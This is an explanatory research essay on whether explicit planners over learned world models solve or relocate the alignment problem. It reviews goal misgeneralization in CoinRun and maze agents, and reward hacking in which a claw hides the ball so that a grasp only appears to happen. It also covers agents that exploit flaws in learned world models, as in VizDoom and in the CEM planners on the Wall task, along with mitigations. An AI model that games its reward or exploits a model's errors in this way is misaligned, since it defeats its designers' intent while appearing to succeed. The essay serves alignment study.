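# Explicit Planners over Learned World Models: Do They Solve the Alignment Problem or Move It?

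## What an explicit planner is, and what it would mean to move the alignment problem

An explicit planner is a search procedure, written by programmers, that chooses an AI system's actions by comparing the likely outcomes of different courses of action. A chess program, for example, can work out the result of any move from the rules of the game. A robot working at a cluttered table has no such complete set of rules, so engineers train a neural network, called a world model, on recorded experience to predict the results of actions. The planner uses the world model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, scores those outcomes with an objective, and carries out the action with the best score.

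*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the alignment problem as the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. Training shapes most of today's systems from end to end, and whatever goals they end up with are encoded in numbers that nobody can simply read off. With an explicit planner, people can write the goal down. This seems to remove the worry that training will instil the wrong goal, since training no longer supplies it. But training still supplies other parts of the system, and the problem may return through them.

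### The parts and how they fit together

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a control system with all the usual parts of a planning system. It performs 104 simulated tasks, from making a virtual dog run to picking up objects with a robot arm. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a compact list of numbers. A dynamics model, which is the world model in the narrow sense, predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. A reward head predicts the immediate reward for that step. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given state, and a policy prior proposes an action that is likely to be good, which gives the search a starting point.

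All five of those parts come from training, but the search does not. The search draws random action sequences (a fraction of them from the policy prior), rolls each one forward through the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards, shifts its sampling towards the better sequences and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, the system executes only the first action and then plans again from the state it reaches. Engineers call this replanning or model predictive control.

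*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) puts the planner's choice into one line, which with slightly simpler symbols reads:

$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\max_{a_{0:H-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i \, r(z_i, a_i) \; + \; \gamma^H V(z_H), \qquad z_{i+1} = f(z_i, a_i)$$

Here *f* is the world model, *z* a latent state, *a* an action, *r* the reward and *V* the value function. *H* is the horizon, the number of steps the search looks ahead, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner picks the action sequence that maximizes the predicted reward over the horizon plus the estimated value of the last state.

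The second term can make up most of the score. Suppose a task gives one point per step forever and γ is 0.99, so the discounted total is 100 points. A planner that looks five steps ahead accounts for about 4.9 of them by prediction, and the value function supplies the other 95. Even if people wrote a perfect *r* by hand, nearly all of the score the planner uses to choose would still be a network's estimate, and an error in *V* would steer the planner just as an error in the goal would.

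Few real systems learn only the world model. TD-MPC2 learns everything except the search, and *Beyond Policy Alignment* (September 2026), a robotics paper, still starts from the same set of learned parts. PlaNet, an earlier agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, learned its state representation, transition model and reward model. Some planners come closer to learning only the world model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that take a picture of the desired end state and score each plan by how close its predicted outcome is to that picture. People wrote the distance formula, but it compares features computed by a trained visual encoder, so two scenes that the encoder cannot tell apart get the same score, however different they are to the person who supplied the picture.

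The usual alternative to an explicit planner is a model-free policy, a single network that takes in an observation and puts out an action, with no separate search or objective at run time. Its designers use a reward to train it, but after training, any goal it has is implicit in its weights. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much such policies plan internally. They cite some evidence that the ingredients of planning can appear, including a simple car-racing agent that learned to predict the outcomes of its actions as a by-product of learning to drive. Both kinds of system may therefore plan, but engineers can locate an explicit planner's goal, whereas they would have to search for a model-free policy's goal in its weights.

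### What can go wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a partner bot always visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent kept following, avoiding every obstacle while collecting repeated penalties. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the system fails because it is no longer competent. Both failures happened out of distribution, on inputs unlike the training data.

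An incompetent agent usually does less harm than a competent one pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that the second kind of agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that ran past the coin. It also suggests that an agent's capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward. An explicit planner makes nearly the same division in its code, between a world model and an objective.

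The designers of the sphere task specified the reward correctly, since they rewarded the agent only for the correct order. In other cases the reward itself is wrong. Ngo and colleagues retell an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified reward while failing to do what the designers wanted. Researchers often call specifying the right reward *outer alignment*, and getting a trained system to adopt the right goal *inner alignment*. An explicit planner with a hand-written objective is an attempt to remove the inner alignment problem, but it doesn't help with outer alignment. If the written objective rewards the appearance of a grasp, the planner will search for actions that produce that appearance.

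Planners are also prone to model exploitation, a failure that model-free policies do not share in operation. A plan scores well in the world model because the model is wrong, then does badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) counts a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, a definition deliberately parallel to one for reward hacking. It is not obvious whether model exploitation is a failure of goals or of capability. The planner fails by the standard of its own written objective, which looks like incompetence. But the failure is not random, because the search picked that plan out of thousands for a high score that came from the model's error.

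### The case for a written goal, and the case against

Supporters of explicit planning care mostly about access to the search process. An Alignment Forum essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding the search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a target that people choose. One reader objected that the networks worth worrying about probably contain no such neat, redirectable search. That objection doesn't apply to an explicit planner, because programmers wrote the search and know where the target goes. *Finding Goals in the World Model* uses hard-coded search of this kind in place of a learned optimizer.

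Some working systems already have this advantage. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested get a new goal image with every problem, without retraining. The sphere-following agent can't be redirected that way. An auditor can also read a written objective and challenge it before the system acts. But the objective gets harder to replace as more of it comes from training. A value function estimates future reward under the goal it was trained on, so an engineer who rewrites *r* and leaves *V* alone has changed only part of the score.

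The first objection is that it is hard to say what we want in terms the system can compute. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* calls this the pointers problem. Human values concern highly abstract things, and it is hard to point an AI at those things instead of at easily measured features of its sensory data. "Keep the patient well" is easy to write down, but the planner needs a function of latent states, and somebody has to find out which numbers in a learned state, if any, represent the patient being well. The essay expresses hope that better tools for interpreting world models would fix this. Until they do, we may be able to read the operations in an objective without knowing what the quantities they act on represent.

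Ngo and colleagues give a small example of how separate parts can make matters worse. An agent plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the next state, and scores the resulting trajectories with a learned reward model. Improving the transition model will probably make the agent fail less often through incompetence. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the improvement also increases goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal and reaches bad outcomes that it would often have missed with a poorer transition model.

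The reward model in this example is learned, so it isn't an example of the design that defenders of written objectives recommend. But a biased value function would do the same damage, and so would a hand-written reward with a mistake in it, although that result would be called reward hacking. The example shows that a more accurate world model doesn't always make a planner safer.

### Why search selects for errors

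There is a further argument against explicit planning, and it needs no bias in any component. It is a fact about picking winners.

Suppose a planner chooses among candidate plans that are all equally good. Its estimate of each plan's value is right on average but has a random error, independent from plan to plan, with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favorable error. With 10 candidates, that estimate exceeds the plan's true value by 1.54 on average, according to a calculation by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. With 100 candidates the excess is 2.51 (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*), and with 1,000 it is about 3.24, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and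 probability density function*. Choosing the highest estimate therefore creates a bias that grows as the planner searches more candidates, though going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles it.

Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse, and a short proof shows that it holds generally. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan, because otherwise the planner would have picked that one. The chosen plan's true value cannot exceed the best plan's. Since the best plan's estimate is correct on average, the chosen plan's estimate must on average be at or above its own true value.

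This overestimation is less worrying by itself than it may seem. It is greatest when all plans have equal true values, and errors that all plans share cancel out when the plans are compared. More importantly, a planner can overrate a plan and still choose a good one. If the true values also vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 plans has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the best-looking of 1,000 plans, those averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The larger search roughly doubles both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen plan, so more search is worthwhile under these assumptions.

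Search does harm when the model's errors vary in size, particularly when they are largest in states that the search can reach but the training data did not cover. There is good reason to expect such errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that planners that use the model's gradients to adjust actions often propose action sequences unlike any in training, which lead the world model into states where its predictions are badly off. Small errors then compound as the model takes its own predictions as input.

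Tian and colleagues measured the consequence by executing a planner's current best plan after every round of search, and found that further search can turn a good plan into a bad one. On a task that requires steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. They ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none.

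The standard statistical remedy is to shrink high estimates towards a prior expectation. In the example with varying true values, halving every estimate eliminates the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan. To choose differently, the planner would need information about which estimates are less reliable, and as Ben-Haim remarks of the Bayesian approach, someone has to supply the probability distributions.

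Some researchers think the architecture itself is the mistake. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argues that if a system is built to maximize an evaluator's output, its designers must make that evaluator robust over a space of plans that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With ten possible actions per step, six steps already allow a million plans. A commenter replied that AI builders will need the benefits of planning and should find a safe way to get them. The author answered that the objection was only to optimizing an evaluator's score, not to planning itself. That concedes little for the designs discussed here, because explicit planners work by maximizing a score.

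### Three questions for each case

Both positions can be true of different systems, so arguing about "planners" in general will settle little. The same three factual questions apply to a video-game agent, a chess engine and a proposed system that nobody has built yet.

The first is what was learned. If training produced the reward head or the value function, neither a good result nor a bad one is strong evidence about written goals.

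The next step is to identify where the failure occurred, which could be in the world model, a learned estimate of reward or value, the written objective, or the search itself. The alignment problem has *moved* if writing down the goal stops the policy from learning a wrong one, but another part of the system produces the same kind of competent, unwanted behaviour. The problem has at least shrunk if the only remaining failures are ordinary mistakes that go away as predictions improve.

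The last question is what happened when engineers gave the planner more time to search, which helps to tell those situations apart. If the predicted and real scores both rose and people liked the result, the earlier failure probably happened because the planner was too weak. If both scores rose but people liked the result less, the written objective is at fault. If the predicted score rose while the real one fell, as in the two rooms, the search is exploiting errors in a learned part, and the engineers have to find out which one.

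## CoinRun: the policy and the value network each learn a wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

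These agents were model-free, which makes them a useful baseline. The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same points on every training level, and the agents ended up with the goal that was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, a replication at the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, but the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

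The learned goal isn't always this simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines another of these agents, which learned to find cheese in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, so the preferences were fairly coherent. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Either result would have been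 hard to guess from the reward.

### What the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic is a value function. Training pushes the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. After training, the actor plays alone and engineers can discard the critic, whereas a planner that relies on a value function has to keep its value function.

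To find out what the value network had learned, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The network's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the estimates, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps were noisy, and the researchers allowed that the coin might still have some influence on the estimates.

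This is an error even if the critic is judged only on how well it predicts reward, because an agent that stands at the end of a level with no coin there, and never turns back, will receive no reward.

The actor and the critic had also learned different wrong goals. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it walked through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, and kept going right. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", although the two networks shared their visual layers and trained on the same rewards.

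This result is a problem for explicit planners. If engineers replaced the actor with a search procedure that maximizes the critic's estimates, the search would presumably move the character to the wall and keep it there, replacing the actor's mistake with the critic's.

### Three planners on the same levels

The behavior of a full planner trained on levels with the coin always at the right would depend on where its score comes from. The cases below are inferences from the CoinRun results, not experiments. Each imagined planner has a learned world model and searches ten steps ahead.

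A planner with a hand-written coin detector and no critic gives 10 points to any plan whose predicted frames show the character touching a coin. The detector recognizes coins by their appearance, so it doesn't depend on where they were in training. If the coin moves, the planner still goes after it, as long as it is within ten steps. If the coin is further away, every plan scores zero and the planner can't rank one direction above another. This is a capability failure, which a deeper search would fix if the world model's predictions stayed accurate.

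The old correlation could still affect the planner through the world model, because every end wall in the model's training data had a coin beside it. When the search reaches a part of the level that is out of view, the model may fill in the usual wall and coin, and the detector will award 10 points for a coin that doesn't exist. The planner would then run right, much as the PPO agent did. When it arrived, however, it would plan again from a real frame with no coin, which could correct the error. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that set themselves intermediate targets, discusses a further safeguard, in which a learned estimator rejects bad targets before the agent pursues them.

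If a reward head trained on recorded rewards replaces the detector, the goal becomes ambiguous. In the recordings, the character earns 10 points when it touches the coin, which is also when it reaches the end of the level, so the rewards fit either goal perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated this ambiguity with a proprietary algorithm that compared the training data with unlabelled images from new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could then select the intended one by choosing between two pictures. After further training on the coin version, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and an agent that pursued the average of both versions got it in 65.42%.

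An ordinary reward head makes that choice without any sign of it. The same problem occurs in much simpler environments. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) describes a gridworld in which a model wrongly learned that a key improved the agent's health, because the agent usually held the key when it ate food, the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) sets a similar test with water that becomes still whenever the agent stops moving. In recordings where the agent always stops at the goal, still water can be mistaken for success. If a CoinRun reward head learns to reward reaching the wall, the planner makes the same error as the PPO agent, and more search only makes it reach the wall more reliably.

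The most interesting case is the planner that scores the next ten steps with a hand-written reward detector and everything after that with a learned critic. The reward is correct, but whether the planner goes for the coin depends on how far away the coin is.

Suppose the coin is five steps to the left and the end wall is 20 steps to the right, with a discount of 0.999 per step, as in the CoinRun experiments. Touching the coin ends the level, so the plan that goes left scores

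$$10 \times 0.999^{5} \approx 9.95.$$

The plan that runs right collects nothing within ten steps. But the critic has learned that a character ten steps from the end will soon have 10 points, so it supplies an estimate of about 9.90, and the plan scores

$$0.999^{10} \times 9.90 \approx 9.80.$$

The planner narrowly picks the coin. If the critic's estimate were too high by another 0.15, the planner would pick the wall. If the coin is instead 15 steps to the left, the detector returns zero for every plan the search can consider, so the critic alone ranks the plans and the character runs right. The critic's error therefore carries over to the planner's choice whenever the coin is beyond the search horizon, and sometimes when it is within it. More search helps here because the choice then depends more on the detector.

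### Tests on real planners

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a planning agent such as MuZero or Dreamer with the goal in one place, moves the goal, and compares the result with a model-free agent. This is surprising, since the CoinRun levels have been available for years.

The nearest thing is a benchmark that Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) present in *AnyGoal*. They trained world models on recordings of experts doing one task, then gave a planner a different task in the same environment. The planner received the new goal state directly and scored each plan by its predicted distance from that state. It searched for plans with the cross-entropy method, a sampling search much like TD-MPC2's. In the base task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In Avoid-T, the agent has to move around while keeping clear of the block.

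LeWorldModel had a success rate of 84.7% on Push-T and 27.3% on Avoid-T. A closely related model, also trained to infer which action caused each change, had the same success rate on Push-T but reached 85.3% on Avoid-T. Predictors that received exact positions instead of images scored above 99% on Avoid-T, so much of the difficulty there was in getting positions from images. But even those predictors did worse on tasks that required precise contact with objects than on the base task.

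The likely cause is that, in the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A world model can therefore predict those recordings well by predicting that the agent will approach the block, whatever action the model is given as input. Nam and colleagues checked for this by holding the state fixed and swapping in other actions. The models' internal predictions changed less in the regions where the experts' behaviour was most uniform. To some extent, the models had learned the goal of the people or programs that produced the data as if it were part of how the environment works.

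There isn't enough evidence to call this goal misgeneralization. Nam and colleagues counted successes but did not report whether the failed runs headed for the block, as an agent with the old goal would, or just wandered. A model whose predictions barely change with the action gives the search little basis for choosing, which suggests incompetence. They also didn't test model-free agents. Still, the results weaken the hope that a planner given a new written goal will simply pursue it.

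Planning does help with ordinary generalization, where the new levels resemble the old ones. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero, which searches over a learned model of rewards, values and actions, on the 16 games of the suite that includes CoinRun. After training on 500 levels per game, MuZero scored 0.50 on unseen levels, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A closely matched agent without a model scored 0.36, and adding a learned model without planning raised its score to 0.45. Most of the gain came from learning the model, and the rest from using it to plan. The training and test levels came from the same distribution, so the coin's placement didn't change between training and testing.

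MuZero did less well when the reward function was new. On robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 97.6% of the time in training and 26.5% on unseen tasks, against 6.8% for the model-free agent. Anand and colleagues suggest that its model may over-represent whatever mattered for the training tasks. MuZero learns both its reward head and its value function, so by the reasoning above, it should also run past a moved coin, and more skilfully than a weaker agent would.

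### Changing the training levels

The easiest remedy is to vary the training levels without changing the architecture. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomization helped further. Such levels are easy to add once someone has noticed that the coin is always by the wall, but it is harder to find the levels that matter when nobody has noticed the pattern.

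*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why rare levels may not be enough to teach the right goal. A level is *distinguishing* if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can do badly on the right one, and α is the share of such levels in training. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that ignores the coin loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average, within some margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, a policy with entirely the wrong goal can count as fully trained.

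Their alternative is to train against regret, which is the gap between what a policy π earns on a level θ and what the best policy would earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary keeps choosing the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, including one where the coin has moved. The guarantee doesn't require knowing in advance what the wrong goal might be.

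In practice the adversary is imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents in three gridworlds. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, the agents learned a wrong goal unless enough of the levels were distinguishing. The share needed was about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. Their strongest regret-based method worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it used a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible score on each level. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the world with keys and chests, because the agent seldom scored high on the distinguishing levels.

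The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels and that the adversary can find or build them. If both hold, it should also help planners, since a reward head or critic could learn from the same levels, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only model-free agents. The critic and world model would still need those levels even if a hand-written coin detector replaced the reward head.

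## Planners that exploit a learned simulator: VizDoom in 2018, robot-control world models in 2026

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where monsters across the room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. They first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. From these recordings they trained a world model that compressed each frame into 64 numbers, then predicted the 64 numbers for the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model and scored it by how many time steps it survived, up to a limit of 2,100.

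In some early runs, the controller found a way to move so that the monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, concludes that the agent won the modelled game by exploiting a flaw in the model. The controller was a trained policy rather than an explicit planner, but this is a very simple case of model exploitation. The controller achieved the right objective, staying alive, but in a model that didn't match the game.

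Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model more random. The model predicted a range of possible next frames, and a temperature setting controlled how widely it sampled from them. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
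| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 on average, and the scenario counted as solved at 750. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect in the model but no better than random in the game. The model was almost deterministic at this setting, and its monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller didn't learn to dodge. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared, and tricks that relied on the model responding in one exact way stopped working reliably. Too much randomness made the modelled game too hard to learn from, which is probably why the real score fell again at 1.30.

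The researchers had to test in the real game to find the best temperature, because the score inside the model was highest where the real score was lowest.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Raising the temperature makes the whole model harder to play in, including the parts it predicts well. Later methods aim to add caution only where the model predicts poorly. Many use an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is sparse, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of uncertainty.

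Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted an uncertainty estimate from the reward. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot gather more. Their agent trains inside the world model on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where *u* estimates how wrong the model is about the result of action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If *u* is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the model is at most its real score. A policy then can't get a high score from the model's mistakes alone.

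The proof starts from the gap between a policy's unpenalized score in the model and its real score, which equals the discount γ times a discounted sum of how much the model overestimates the next state's value at each step. If no reward is larger than r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1−γ). Each overestimate is therefore at most r_max/(1−γ) times the error in the model's predicted probabilities, so setting λ to γ·r_max/(1−γ) makes the penalty large enough to offset every overestimate.

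Nobody has an estimate guaranteed never to fall below the true error. Yu and colleagues assumed one for the theorem but in practice used the variance their learned models predicted. The theoretical penalty is also very large. With γ at 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities subtracts almost the maximum reward for one step. Engineers can use much smaller weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used an ensemble of five models and a λ of 1 to train policies for real robots.

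*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied the same kind of penalty to a simulated four-legged robot. A larger λ brought the reward in the world model closer to the reward in the simulator, but lowered the task reward the policy achieved in the world model.

### How the cross-entropy method finds a plan

Many recent robot-control systems search through a learned world model each time they need a plan, instead of training a policy inside it. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues studied three publicly released models used this way: DINO-WM, LeWorldModel (LeWM) and JEPA-WM. All three predict the features of future camera images instead of the images themselves. DINO-WM gets its features from a ready-made image encoder, while LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together. The planner scores each plan by how close the predicted features are to those of the goal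 image.

The standard planner for DINO-WM and LeWM is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. Each sequence has 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
2. Run every sequence through the world model, which predicts one state per block, and measure the distance from the last predicted state to the goal.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the smallest distance, and refit the distribution to them.
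4. Repeat until there have been 30 rounds, then return the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

The planner thus evaluates 9,000 sequences. The distribution usually narrows over successive rounds, so the search examines a smaller region in more detail. If the model's predictions for that region are too optimistic, the later rounds will concentrate on plans that would turn out worse than predicted.

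The two-room task from the opening section, where success peaked after 11 rounds, is Wall, and the model was DINO-WM. When Tian and colleagues extended the search from 30 rounds to 60, the success rate fell further, from 0.39 to 0.28. The final 30-round plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The success rate fell less with LeWM. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it went from 0.68 to 0.64, and the final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier. On TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door, it went from 0.80 to 0.77. Meanwhile, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

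MPPI, a planner that weights all its samples by score instead of keeping only the best, has the same problem as CEM. Seven combinations in the study lost at least 14% of their solved problems, and they included MPPI and all three world models. The largest loss was 68%, with MPPI on Wall.

The researchers also executed 50 candidates from individual rounds on Wall to check whether differences in predicted cost matched differences in true cost. In round 10, on average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors, which is the selection effect described in the opening section.

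### Why the model cannot reject its own bad plans

Tian and colleagues tested several scores for filtering out bad plans after the search has run, using problems that CEM had solved at some point. They measured how often each score rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A standard novelty test, the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These poor results make sense because the search picks every plan, good or bad, for a predicted end state that looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame.

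The researchers could compare the failing plan with the working plan it replaced on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. An auditor who could read the objective and see the predicted outcome would have approved the wrong plan each time. This weakens the case for written goals, since a readable objective is of limited use to an auditor if the prediction it scores is false.

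Banning unusual actions wasn't enough either. When the researchers limited every action to the range in the training data, CEM still went on to lose 37% of the problems it had solved on Wall, down from 52%. On Cube the share stayed at 16%, because most of the bad plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose is to check whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted outcome. They trained a small network to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, they apply this network to the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if the inferred actions differ from those in the plan.

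The network infers only the sum of the five actions in each block. An agent that moves right twice and up three times ends up in the same place whatever the order, so the two states can't reveal the individual actions. On TwoRoom, the network could infer the sum almost perfectly, but a version that tried to infer each action did no better than guessing the average. With *g* for the network, *s* for the sum of a block's actions, *ĉ* for the predicted cost and *H* for the number of blocks, the planner minimizes

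$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2 .$$

CEM only ranks candidates within a round, so a penalty that tends to be larger for bad plans can steer the search away from them even if it doesn't identify them reliably. In the test on 50 candidates, 80% of a predicted difference still carried over in round 20 when the planner used the check.

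The results for CEM's final plan on Wall, without replanning, show how the check compares with other remedies:

| Remedy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, all 30 rounds | 0.39 |
| Actions limited to the training range | 0.52 |
| Search stopped at its best round | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement in an ensemble of five | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| World model fine-tuned on corrected labels | 0.82 |

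The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the researchers measured it. It raised CEM's success rate on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79, and MPPI's with JEPA-WM on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94. Success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41 on Reacher, where joint torques control a simulated arm and don't simply add up. The check did not significantly improve planners that seldom lost solved problems, and the success rate of one of these fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

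The check also relies on a trained network, so a search could in principle exploit that network's errors too. This may have happened on Wall, where CEM's success rate with the check was 0.65 instead of 0.76 when it ran for 60 rounds. That is still far better than 0.28, but the extra search did some harm even with the check.

### Faulty labels, and what replanning repairs

The last row of the table refers to a mistake in the Wall data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. CEM exploited the contradiction with plans whose actions were too large, and it lost 52% of solved problems. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut that share to 5%, while the same fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped.

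So the most dramatic result in the study comes largely from an ordinary data error, which people could fix once they knew about it. Four of the seven bad combinations involve Wall, but Tian and colleagues report no such fault for Cube or Reacher, where LeWM's planners also lost solved problems. The Wall failure occurred without anyone planting the error or training a wrong goal, and the planners' search found an error that the usual test of the model had missed.

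Replanning hides some of these failures. DINO-WM's released settings for Wall stop each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then let the agent plan again from where it ends up. With those settings, CEM had a success rate of 0.88 after two plans, and the check raised it only to 0.89, so anyone using them would hardly have noticed the problem. But on Cube, CEM with replanning reached 0.70, and the check raised it to 0.81. Replanning corrects the planner's starting state, but the next search uses the same faulty model. It also can't help if the first plan does something irreversible, such as knocking an object off a table.

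### Letting the model judge plans that it did not shape

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a different search method, which adjusts a plan step by step along the model's gradient. Their task was to steer a simulated four-legged "ant" through a maze. In the first 10 steps of search, the real error at the end of a plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

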